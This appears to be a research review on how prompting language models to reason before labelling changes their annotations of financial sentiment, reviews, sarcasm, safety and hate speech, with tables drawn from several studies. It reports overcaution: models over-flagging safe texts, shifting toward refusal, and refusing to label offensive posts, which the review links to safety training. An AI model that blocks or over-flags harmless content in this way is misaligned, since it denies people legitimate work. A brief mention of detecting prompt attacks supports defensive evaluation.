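The inference from order requires prompts that differ only in what they ask the model to write and when, but these prompts also define "YES" differently. The label-only prompt defines it as a headline that is good for the company's share price in the short term, while the other three define it as "good news". Opening a small regional office, for example, is good news, but few investors would expect it to move the share price, and the human annotators would probably have labelled the sentence neutral. The "good news" wording could therefore push labels from neutral to positive under every prompt that asks for an explanation, which is the error GPT-4.1 made most often.

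This is a serious alternative explanation for the half of the loss that appears when the model gives its label first, but it is incomplete. Every prompt also repeats the question about the share price. GPT-4o's reasoning prompt contained the same phrase, yet the proportions of its labels barely changed, so the phrase would have to affect GPT-4.1 much more than GPT-4o.

The "UNKNOWN" label is a problem for all four prompts. Annotators chose "neutral" when they expected no effect on the share price, and a reader can be quite certain that a sentence will have none. A model told to answer "UNKNOWN" only if it is uncertain has no natural label for a plainly irrelevant sentence. If writing out reasoning makes a model more certain, it will use "UNKNOWN" less, and the neutral share will fall even if its assessment of the news hasn't changed. A prompt for the same dataset in *Decision Models for Financial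 NLP* (2026) avoids this by defining a neutral sentence as a factual one with no clear influence on the share price, or one whose opposing signals balance.

There is slight evidence that the labels made the larger models perform worse. In *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), two far smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.79 and 0.78 on the Financial PhraseBank, while GPT-4o's best score was 0.776. The small models did worse than GPT-4o on positive sentences but made up for it mainly on neutral ones, with an F1 of about 0.85, compared with 0.79 calculated from GPT-4o's confusion matrix. Other differences between the two studies could also explain these results.

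The answer-first prompt gave o3-mini its best score at all four levels of agreement, between two and four points above label-only. Because o3-mini reasons internally under every prompt, its "answer-first" label already follows several hundred tokens of reasoning, and order should make little difference. Something in the prompt other than the position of the explanation improved its labels, perhaps the wording or the request to justify them. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score, so the gap between label-only and answer-first doesn't show that asking a model to explain itself generally lowers its score.

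A better design would keep the wording fixed and change only the order. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a question about alphabetical order. Both prompts request the same two fields, "think" and "answer", but in a different order, so a stray phrase could not explain a difference in the results. A similar pair of prompts would be easy to write for sentiment.

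Evidence from other tasks suggests that neither order is better in general. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) compared the two orders on five datasets in which a model answers from a document and cites its evidence. The order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three of them, mostly in favour of answering first, but not Gemini 1.5's. On a reasoning puzzle, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that making the model state its conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning prompt. The answer to such a puzzle depends on intermediate steps, which many sentences of financial news don't have.

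### An airline with emptier planes

In one sentence from the Financial PhraseBank, an airline's traffic, measured in revenue passenger kilometres, rose 3.2% in January while its capacity, measured in available seat kilometres, rose 12.2%. The human annotators unanimously labelled the sentence positive, perhaps only because both numbers went up.

The load factor, the share of seat-kilometres that the airline sold, is traffic divided by capacity. It fell to 1.032 / 1.122, or 0.92, of its previous value. An airline that had filled 75% of its seats the year before would now fill 69%. It would be paying to fly more empty seats and might have to cut fares to fill them, which an investor could reasonably treat as bad news.

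| Model | Label-only | Answer-first | Short reasoning-first | Long reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Positive | Negative | Negative | Neutral |
| GPT-4.1 | Negative | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| o3-mini | Neutral | Negative | Negative | Negative |

Every explanation with these labels included the point that capacity had outgrown traffic. The scoring counts every label except GPT-4o's "positive" as an error, although the argument behind the others is sound, if limited. Vamvourellis and Mehta say that they measure agreement with human readers, not the accuracy of predictions about share prices.

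The models did not always need to write out their reasoning to answer "negative". GPT-4.1 gave that label without any explanation, and GPT-4o switched to it with the answer-first prompt, before writing its argument about load factors. Either the models can make this comparison without writing it down, or they reached the label in some other way and justified it afterward.

Share prices can't easily show whether a model or the annotators labelled the news correctly. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) tested twelve sentiment models and found that none had a statistically significant association with next-day returns. A model could therefore label news more accurately than the annotators without predicting returns any better.

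Most of the "errors", however, are not of this kind. With short reasoning, sentences that humans called positive and GPT-4.1 called negative made up only 0.6% of the dataset (about 29 sentences), while neutral sentences that it called positive made up 21.1% (more than a thousand). A second example in the paper is closer to the larger group. It describes a property trust that "acquires, owns, and operates" offices in four American cities, and its human label is neutral. With the long reasoning prompt, GPT-4o called it positive because it said the trust was expanding its portfolio, and o3-mini called it positive under all four prompts for similar reasons. In this case, the reasoning introduced an expansion that the sentence doesn't report.

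Small changes in sales produced a third pattern. One company's net sales rose from 93.2 to 93.6 million euros, which the annotators labeled positive. GPT-4.1 agreed under three prompts but answered "negative" after long reasoning, because growth of 0.4% might disappoint investors. Asking o3-mini for an explanation of any kind changed its label from positive to neutral. Labels moved in several directions in individual cases, and the fall in GPT-4.1's neutral share is only the net result.

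### Longer answers and lower scores

Vamvourellis and Mehta also sorted each model's replies into five groups by length. With the long reasoning prompt, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 fell from 0.820 for the shortest fifth of its replies to 0.490 for the longest, and o3-mini's fell from 0.850 to 0.446. They describe a decline across all models and prompts, and interpret it as a sign of "overthinking", in which extra reasoning leads a model away from a correct first impression.

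GPT-4o's answer-first replies are one exception to this pattern, scoring 0.704 in the shortest group and 0.754 in the longest. A bigger problem is that the groups contain different sentences. A model can label and explain a plain statement of fact in a line or two, but it will usually write more about a sentence with mixed signals. Sentences with mixed signals would have lower scores even if reply length had no effect. The mix of labels may also differ between the groups, and macro-F1 is sensitive to that.

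Testing whether length causes errors would require making a model write more about the same sentences. The short and long reasoning prompts come close to such a test, and their results suggest that writing more does not generally cause more errors. Long reasoning produced longer replies than short reasoning, yet GPT-4.1 scored higher with it at every level of annotator agreement, and GPT-4o did at three levels out of four. Both models still scored lower with long reasoning than with the label-only prompt.

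The study provides little evidence that reasoning helps with ambiguous sentences. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.1 ever scored higher with reasoning than without it, although the gap between label-only and short reasoning prompts was smaller where annotators disagreed (about five points for GPT-4.1, compared with eleven on unanimous sentences). Reasoning also lowered GPT-4.1's score more on hard-to-read sentences than on the most readable quarter.

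### Reviews with the reasoning switched on and off

Some models' internal reasoning can be turned on or off, which allows a comparison with an identical prompt. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, did this for seven open models, using a prompt that asked for a sentiment label followed by a brief explanation. The models gave the label and then explained it when reasoning was off, and reasoned before doing both when it was on.

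The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, when the reasoning was on and the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Film reviews, 2 labels | Product reviews, 5 labels | Online comments, 27 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 2B | +0.1 | −10.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.5 | −6.0 | +1.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.9 | −2.5 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.5 | +6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.6 | +4.2 | +6.5 |
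| Magistral 24B | +2.1 | +12.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.5 | −0.7 | +6.9 |

Reasoning made little difference when the choice was between positive and negative, and it slightly improved the results of five models. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim that reasoning lowers F1 on two-way sentiment by up to 19.9 points. That figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which were trained differently, so it doesn't show the effect of turning on reasoning in a given model. The gap also disappeared when the prompt included examples.

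The five-label reviews are the closest match to the film-review task on which GPT-3.5 moved towards neutral. On these reviews, reasoning lowered F1 by less than three points for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3 32B. It lowered F1 by at least four points for two small models and raised it by at least four for three larger ones. Magistral gained 12 points, partly because it scored only 66.1 without reasoning; worked examples alone raised that score to 81.6.

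Huang and Wang read some of the outputs and found that reasoning models often hedged about clearly positive reviews, for instance by mentioning a weak subplot, and that this occasionally reversed the label. *SenseAI* (2026) describes something similar in financial news, where a model labeled "strong revenues despite market conditions" as "slightly bullish" instead of "bullish". Hedging should affect labels more when the scheme has middle categories, because with only two labels a small reservation has to outweigh the rest of the review to change the result. Huang and Wang report F1 scores and not label counts, so their results can't confirm that the models used the middle categories more often.

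### Sarcasm and implied meaning

Reasoning might help models detect sarcasm, because the literal meaning of a sarcastic tweet differs from the intended one. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with answers prompted by "Let's think step by step", running each of nine models five times. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. On 1,400 tweets whose writers had marked them as sarcastic or not, some models' accuracy changed by more than 20 points.

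Guo and colleagues do not give the share of tweets that each model called sarcastic, but it can be estimated from their scores. Gemma 3 4B's direct answers had an accuracy and a macro-F1 of 28.55%. With two labels, these scores can be equal only if the correct answers divide evenly between the labels (unless every answer is correct), so Gemma's correct answers on sarcastic tweets made up about 14.3% of all tweets, as did its correct answers on sincere ones. Only 200 of the 1,400 tweets, or 14.3%, are sarcastic, so Gemma must have caught nearly all of them. It must also have called most of the sincere tweets sarcastic, which means it called about 86% of all tweets sarcastic. The same algebra gives the approximate shares for the other models, assuming nearly all their replies were usable.

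| Model | Accuracy, direct → step by step | Share labelled sarcastic (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 28.6% → 50.1% | 86% → 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1% → 58.6% | 82% → 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% → 56.2% | 22% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.8% → 66.9% | 53% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.9% → 72.3% | 37% → 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.8% → 82.9% | 30% → 30% |

These label shifts are as large as GPT-3.5's on film reviews, and they run in opposite directions. Asking the models to think step by step cut the share of texts Qwen labelled sarcastic by about 31 points and raised Llama's by about 35. After reasoning, the three small models labelled between 51% and 63% of texts sarcastic, which was much closer to one another than before but still far above the true share. Qwen and Gemma became more accurate largely because they stopped calling nearly everything sarcastic. That is an improvement, but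 it isn't good evidence that reasoning helped them understand sarcasm.

The larger models provide better evidence that reasoning helps. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more accurate on both sarcasm and a separate set of ironic tweets, and improved further with longer reasoning, reaching 70.9% on sarcasm. Kimi K2 gained only a point on sarcasm from the simple instruction but rose from 61.4% to 77.2% with long reasoning. GPT-5.2 rose from 82.8% to 86.5% with long reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate on both sets with step-by-step instructions, but it can reason unprompted and may have done so in its direct answers too.

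Two studies of related tasks also found mixed effects. In *PerSo* (2026), which tests how well models interpret persuasive conversations, reasoning lowered the largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on speakers' beliefs from 80.5% to 79.0%. The study attributes this to beliefs being mostly explicit in the text, and concludes that reasoning helps most where the text is ambiguous. But *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning can hurt even when meaning is implied, since it made 30 of 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. A reviewer who writes that some of the jokes are funny usually implies that others aren't, and a model that takes "some" literally could miss the criticism. Reasoning did improve the larger Qwen3 models' understanding of other implications that depend on context. Neither study measured sentiment labels, so applying these results to reviews is a guess.

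Studies that make these comparisons should also record how much the models reasoned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that several models set to low effort produced no reasoning tokens on most requests, and that one configuration with a budget of 8,000 tokens typically used fewer than ten. If a sentiment study finds no difference between two such settings, the model may not have reasoned in either.

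## Toxicity and safety classification with and without reasoning

Few sentiment studies report how many individual labels changed when a model reasoned first. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give these counts for a related task, classifying texts as safe or unsafe. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it gave only a label. When it reasoned first, it correctly labeled 705 of them safe but wrongly flagged 63 other safe texts, which left 453 false positives.

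With reasoning, it also missed many more unsafe texts. It missed 998 of the 3,854 it had caught without reasoning, and caught only 45 that it had missed before.

| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe texts | Safe texts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 2,856 | 390 |
| Flagged only without reasoning | 998 | 705 |
| Flagged only with reasoning | 45 | 63 |
| Never flagged | 1,649 | 7,316 |
| Total | 5,548 | 8,474 |

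Reasoning corrected 750 labels but made 1,061 correct ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.9%. Chegini and colleagues cite the 705 cleared texts and the 63 new flags as an example of reasoning raising accuracy, but this model's accuracy rose only on the safe texts.

Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model, also flagged fewer texts when it reasoned, yet its accuracy rose. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

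| Model and condition | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no reasoning | 69.5 | 12.9 | 35.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 52.3 | 5.3 | 23.9 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no reasoning | 79.9 | 20.8 | 44.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning | 71.7 | 11.3 | 35.2 | 82.0 |

According to the reference labels, 39.6% of the texts are unsafe. Qwen had been flagging too many and Llama too few, so a similar drop in flags helped one and hurt the other. (Falcon-7B had moved in the opposite direction, flagging more comments when it had to explain itself.)

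Whether such a drop raises accuracy depends on the share of texts that are unsafe. For Llama, reasoning lowered the false positive rate by 7.6 points and the true positive rate by 17.2. The gain on safe texts outweighs the loss on unsafe ones only if fewer than 7.6 / (7.6 + 17.2), or about 31%, of the texts are unsafe. The same calculation gives about 54% for Qwen. If these error rates held for a set of comments that was 10% unsafe, reasoning would make both models more accurate.

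### The texts, models and prompts

Judging whether a text is unsafe is similar to judging whether a comment is toxic, but the two labels can differ. For example, a polite request for help building a weapon is unsafe but not toxic, and a crude insult can be toxic even if it puts nobody in danger. The study covers users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Its closest dataset to comment moderation is probably ToxicChat, which contains real user messages labelled for toxicity. OpenAI Moderation, whose texts are labelled for several kinds of undesired content, is also fairly close. The other message sets are AegisSafety and part of WildGuard, and the replies come from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the rest of WildGuard.

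Chegini and colleagues tested nine classifiers on these texts. Five are standard models (two from Llama-3 and three from Qwen2.5), and three are reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). The ninth is a Llama-3-8B that the researchers trained further on about 128,000 safety examples, each with written reasoning.

The researchers gave the standard models either a prompt that asked only for a label or one that asked for reasoning first. They turned off reasoning in the reasoning models by starting each reply with an empty thinking section, so the models went straight to their answers.

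The two prompts for standard models also differ in their sample replies. Each prompt has two, and those in the label-only prompt contain just a label. The reasoning-first prompt for user messages adds sample reasons, and the reason in its unsafe example is that the message "requests instructions for illegal or harmful activities". A model could take this as the definition of unsafe and label a hateful message safe because it requests nothing. The sample reason might therefore account for some of the drop in flagged messages. It can't explain the results for the reasoning models, because an empty thinking section can turn off their reasoning without any change to the instruction.

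Averages over the nine classifiers hide large differences between datasets. The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when the four larger standard models reasoned. The unsafe shares are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and error rates.

| Dataset | Unsafe share | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | about 13% | +0.6 | +0.5 | +4.7 | +1.0 |
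| OpenAI Moderation | about 31% | +10.5 | +1.6 | +13.5 | +10.7 |
| BeaverTails | about 57% | −6.9 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| AegisSafety | about 64% | −9.2 | −3.6 | −3.0 | −4.8 |

With reasoning, all four models gained accuracy on two datasets where most texts are safe, and nearly all lost accuracy on two where most are unsafe. A general drop in how often the models flag texts would produce this pattern. XSTest fits it less well, because two of the four models lost accuracy there even though only about 17% of its texts are unsafe. Still, researchers should check a benchmark's share of unsafe texts before expecting an accuracy gain from reasoning to carry over to other texts.

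### Cut-offs and rankings

A model may flag more or fewer texts because its ability to tell unsafe texts from safe ones has changed, or because its threshold for flagging has changed. To separate these two causes, Chegini and colleagues used the model's score for each text as well as its label.

The score is the probability of "Unsafe" divided by the combined probability of "Safe" and "Unsafe", measured at the point where the model has to write its label. It runs from 0 to 1, and the model flags a text when the score exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 0.5, which means that a text is flagged when "Unsafe" is more probable than "Safe". Raising the threshold produces fewer flags, both correct and mistaken.

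AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones, without depending on a single cut-off. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

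Two invented models with six texts each show how accuracy and AUROC can come apart.

| | Scores of unsafe texts | Scores of safe texts | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 8/9 | 3/6 |
| Model B | 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 8/9 | 5/6 |

Both models give the unsafe text the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one unsafe and one safe text, so their rankings are equally good. Model A is less accurate only because all its scores are above 0.5, so it flags every text. A cut-off of 0.75 would give it the same accuracy as Model B.

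Llama-3-1B, the smallest model in the study, had a problem like Model A's. Without reasoning, its accuracy averaged 54.5% over the safety datasets. On XSTest it was 34.5%, so the model must have flagged more than half of the safe replies there. Reasoning raised its average accuracy to 65.8%, but its AUROC fell from 0.801 to 0.733, with declines on eight of the nine datasets.

With reasoning, the model's accuracy rose because it flagged fewer safe texts, even though it became worse at telling safe and unsafe texts apart. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that reasoning helped the model recognise unsafe texts. Raising the cut-off for flagging would probably have improved accuracy about as much without reasoning, though choosing a cut-off requires some texts with human labels.

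Other studies have found that reasoning changes how readily a model acts but does not improve its decisions overall. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B and two other models tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted toward refusing. None of the four consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This is only indirect evidence about annotation, because refusing a request is different from labelling a text.

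*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) is closer to annotation. It tested how well Gemini, Claude and GPT models detect messages that attempt to manipulate a chatbot. F1 was lower with thinking on in every comparison. But all the scores use a cut-off of 0.5, so the models may have ranked the messages just as well with thinking on and flagged too many or too few. The thinking was also brief, with a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and low effort for GPT.

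### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

A platform that handles millions of messages may be unable to tolerate many false alarms. Chegini and colleagues therefore raised each model's cut-off until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, then measured the share of unsafe texts it still caught, which they call recall at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives averages over the safety datasets, first without reasoning and then with it.

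| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 → 65.8 | 0.801 → 0.733 | 21.7 → 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 → 77.7 | 0.882 → 0.852 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 → 78.9 | 0.876 → 0.855 | 33.5 → 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 → 81.9 | 0.885 → 0.886 | 32.6 → 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 → 81.8 | 0.879 → 0.882 | 36.1 → 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 → 80.6 | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7 → 8.1 |
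| K2-Think | 81.7 → 82.4 | 0.889 → 0.881 | 39.8 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9 → 80.2 | 0.894 → 0.880 | 39.9 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 → 80.6 | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0 → 13.8 |

The paper's main claim is that reasoning raises accuracy but lowers recall at strict cut-offs. Recall at these cut-offs fell in all nine averages. The evidence for higher accuracy is weaker on these datasets, because accuracy rose for seven models but by less than one point for three of them. AUROC fell for seven models.

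The fine-tuned model had the largest absolute drop. At the strict cut-off, it caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. With reasoning and the default cut-off, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At those rates, if a platform received 10,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, the model would catch 77 unsafe messages and wrongly flag about 1,515 safe ones. At the strict cut-off, it would wrongly flag 99 safe messages with or without reasoning, but would catch 40 unsafe messages without reasoning and 14 with it.

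The gap narrows at higher false positive rates. At a rate of 5%, the same model caught 62.6% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 46.0% with it. Chegini and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across datasets, but there are exceptions within the averages. On ToxicChat, at a false positive rate of 1%, the original Llama-3-8B caught 43.9% with reasoning and 40.6% without it.

On ToxicChat, reasoning seems to have roughly halved the fine-tuned model's false alarms at the default cut-off, although it caught fewer unsafe messages when both versions had to meet the same strict limit on false alarms (1%, 3% or 5%). With reasoning and the default cut-off, the model wrongly flagged 6.7% of safe messages. The paper doesn't give the matching rate without reasoning, but it was probably about 13% to 15%. Without reasoning, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of safe messages would have caught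 85.9% of the unsafe ones, for an accuracy of about 94%. The model's actual accuracy without reasoning was 86.7%, so its default cut-off must have been looser than that.

Most annotation projects store whichever label the model writes and never adjust the cut-off, so the changes at 0.5 matter more to them than recall at a 1% false positive rate. Recall at that strict rate matters to platforms and to anyone who uses scores to decide which texts a person should check.

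### Confidence during the reasoning

Recall at a strict cut-off falls when a model is very confident about its mistakes. After reasoning, the fine-tuned model's scores were mostly below 0.1 or above 0.9, for both right and wrong labels. If more than 1% of safe texts score 0.99, the cut-off has to go above 0.99 to exclude them, which also excludes every unsafe text with that score. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tended to have less extreme scores, so a high cut-off could exclude them and keep many correct flags. Model judges, which grade other models' answers, show a similar concentration of probability, known as sharpening.

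Chegini and colleagues stopped the model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the probability of "Unsafe" to see when the confidence appeared. One published trace uses a ToxicChat message, labeled safe by humans, that asks for a one-minute video script about making money with AI tools. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Unsafe" started at 9% and dropped to 0% while its reasoning described the request as a creative project. The next sentence began with "However", and the probability swung between 11% and 91%. It settled near 99% when the reasoning turned to people who might be vulnerable to scams.

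Individual readings in the trace are noisy. Early on, the probability jumped from 9% to 96% for a single word and then fell back to 11%, perhaps because the researchers had cut the sentence off partway. The overall trend is still fairly clear, and it is clearer in a second trace, where the probability for the message "Hey, I have a query" rose from 0% to 99% as the model reasoned that the question might be legitimate or might lead to a harmful request.

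The researchers also averaged such traces over many texts and found that the probability of "Unsafe" rose steadily. These averages include only false positives, the safe texts that the model ended up flagging. A text in that group must finish above 50%, so any that started lower had to rise. The probability presumably fell for the 705 safe texts that Llama-3-8B cleared, and an average over all safe texts might well fall too. The traces are good evidence that reasoning can make a model almost certain of a mistake, but they don't show that reasoning generally raises the probability of "Unsafe" for safe texts.

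Reasoning did not cause most of these mistakes either. Llama-3-8B flagged 453 safe texts after reasoning, and it also flagged 390 of them without reasoning. In those 390 cases, reasoning failed to correct the error and probably increased the model's confidence in the wrong label.

A result from the study's second task, in which models checked whether an answer agreed with a source document, supports this explanation for the lost recall. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B wrongly rejected only 2.4% of good answers after reasoning, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude. Its recall at the 1% limit rose from 26.6% without reasoning to 70.6% with it.

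*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports that outcomes varied little when a model continued several times from the first fifth of its reasoning. Its researchers conclude that the thinking mostly justifies a decision the model has already reached. In the video trace, by contrast, the probability was still changing a lot well into the reasoning. The two findings concern different tasks and models, and one trace chosen as an illustration can't show how common late changes are.

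### Attempts to recover the lost recall

One remedy was to score each text with and without reasoning and average the results. This worked well for QwQ-32B on the document-checking task. Recall at the 1% limit was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the average. The average also had an accuracy of 86.0%, slightly higher than either version alone.

Averaging helped less with safety classification. The researchers published averaged safety scores only for the five standard models. For three of them, averaging beat the versions with and without reasoning, but by little more than a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, averaging gave a recall of 34.3%, compared with 33.5% without reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, it gave only 33.0%, below the 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging also takes two runs per text and requires access to the label probabilities.

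The researchers also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage certain, from 60% to 99%. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, which had reached 49.4% without reasoning under the ordinary prompt. The instruction also helped some of the runs without reasoning, and Chegini and colleagues report that runs without reasoning still did better overall.

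In the published version of their paper, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) added a test of whether one-sided reasoning caused the lower recall. They made Llama-3-8B list reasons for both labels before choosing one. On AegisSafety, its recall at the 1% limit rose from 15.9% with ordinary reasoning to about 21%, whichever side came first, compared with 44.0% without reasoning. They also repeated part of the experiment with the labels in capitals and in lower case. Qwen2.5-32B still did better without reasoning on ToxicChat, by about 13 points in both formats, so the capitalization of the labels doesn't explain the result.

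A researcher who can't obtain the probabilities could ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but this was a poor substitute. The researchers tested both scoring methods with a prompt that asked for such a number. When they scored texts by token probability, QwQ-32B's average recall at the 1% limit was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. When they used the stated numbers, it was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. On several datasets, the stated numbers gave a recall of zero. Chegini and colleagues think models state only a few distinct values. If many safe and unsafe texts all get 95, for example, no cut-off can separate them.

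### Antisemitism and implicit hate

Hate speech is a harder test of whether reasoning helps, because much of it is implicit. A writer may use irony or coded language, and a news report may quote a slur to condemn it. As with sarcasm, step-by-step reasoning might help a model tell these cases apart.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) designed a prompt for this purpose in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*. They tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted but which critics consider a threat to free speech. Someone who rejects that definition would dispute some of the labels.

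The Guided-CoT prompt takes the model through five steps. The model first breaks the post down, then checks it for sarcasm, coded language, quotation and news reporting. Next it assesses whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, compares the post with the definition and its examples, and judges the author's stance towards Jewish people.

Each model labelled every tweet 30 times, and the majority label counted as its answer. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66 for the antisemitic class using the guided prompt. This was 0.09 higher than with either the definition and examples alone or the instruction "Let's think step by step". Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.13 higher with the guided prompt than with the step-by-step instruction. On an earlier version of the dataset, the 70B model scored 0.73, compared with 0.70 for a GPT-3.5 model that other researchers had trained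 for the task.

The content of the steps seems to matter more than reasoning itself. In runs with one answer per tweet, the plain step-by-step instruction had mixed effects, while the guided prompt improved every model. Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. Scores fell when they removed the check for sarcasm, awareness-raising or the author's overall stance, but removing the comparison with the definition may have improved most models' scores.

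The study can't show how reasoning compares with a label-only prompt because it didn't test one. Even its simplest setup let the model write freely and summarise the post before giving a label. The researchers chose this design because earlier work had found that strict output formats reduce performance.

It also reports its main results as F1, without tabulating true and false positive rates. An F1 of 0.66 on these tweets could mean that the model caught 60% of antisemitic posts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest, or that it caught 80% and wrongly flagged about 13%. The model would label about 14% of tweets antisemitic in the first case and 25% in the second, a large difference for anyone measuring how common antisemitism is.

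With the guided prompt, models also refused or failed to answer less often. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.07% of posts. A refusal leaves a post without a label, so if a model refuses the most offensive posts more often than others, the share labelled hateful will be too low. Prompts that reduce refusals can therefore change the label distribution even if no completed label changes.

Patel and colleagues found that the models still labelled posts, including neutral reports and quotations, as antisemitic merely because they contained offensive words or stereotypes. Some flagged a typing error that resembled a slur. The two Gemma models caught many antisemitic posts but also flagged so many other posts that the researchers left both models out of most of the analysis. Earlier research cited in the paper is also mixed. One study found that step-by-step explanations helped models detect implicit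 hate, and another found that models were oversensitive to it.

### Over-flagging and its possible causes

Models can over-flag heavily even when they reason. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B label 500 social media posts from the HateXplain dataset. The models reasoned step by step before labelling, sometimes while playing a person with a particular background. Human annotators had labelled 60% of the posts normal, 15% offensive and 25% hate speech. All three models tended to choose a more severe label than the annotators had.

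The paper shows over-flagging rates only in a chart, but the label shares it publishes for three political personas imply minimum rates. With a right-wing persona, GPT-OSS labelled 29% of posts normal. Even if all of those labels were correct, it flagged at least 31 of every 60 normal posts as offensive or hateful, a false positive rate of 52% or more. With the same persona, the minimum is about 58% for Qwen3 and 65% for Mistral. All three models labelled fewer posts normal with the left-wing persona, so their minimum rates are higher.

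Reasoning doesn't appear to be the main cause. The researchers also ran the prompts without the instruction to think step by step, and the scores hardly changed. Without a persona, macro-F1 was 48.8% with the instruction and 48.2% without it for GPT-OSS, 45.6% and 44.3% for Mistral, and 50.9% and 48.8% for Qwen3. The number of flags could have changed even though the scores were similar, and the paper doesn't give over-flagging rates without the instruction.

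The version without the instruction still asked for the words that justified the label, so it was an answer-first prompt rather than a label-only baseline. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 are also reasoning models, and GPT-OSS ran at medium effort, so dropping the instruction may not have stopped it from reasoning. Mistral provides the cleanest comparison, but its 1.3-point difference is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

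QwQ-32B also over-flagged texts in the safety experiment. On OpenAI Moderation, it caught 96.9% of unsafe texts after reasoning but wrongly flagged 31.8% of safe ones, so it flagged about 52% of all texts when only about 31% were unsafe. Its accuracy was 77.1% with reasoning and 75.1% without, so it probably made many of the same mistakes when it didn't reason.

In Kotte's test on hateful tweets, brief reasoning even lowered the share of tweets that two of the three models flagged.

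A more likely source of over-flagging is the way developers train models to be safe. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison of models with different training. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which were trained on human ratings of their answers, labelled too many texts abusive. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions but without such ratings, labelled too few. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompts. The researchers who ran the comparison suggest that training on ratings made the first two models more cautious, and that the other two had learned from data in which abusive examples were rare.

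## Label probabilities and the causes proposed for the shift

Safety training may explain why a model flags too many texts under every prompt, but not why it labels the same texts differently when it must also justify its labels. The label probabilities provide some evidence about this change, because a model can become much more certain without changing its label.

### Reading a label's probability

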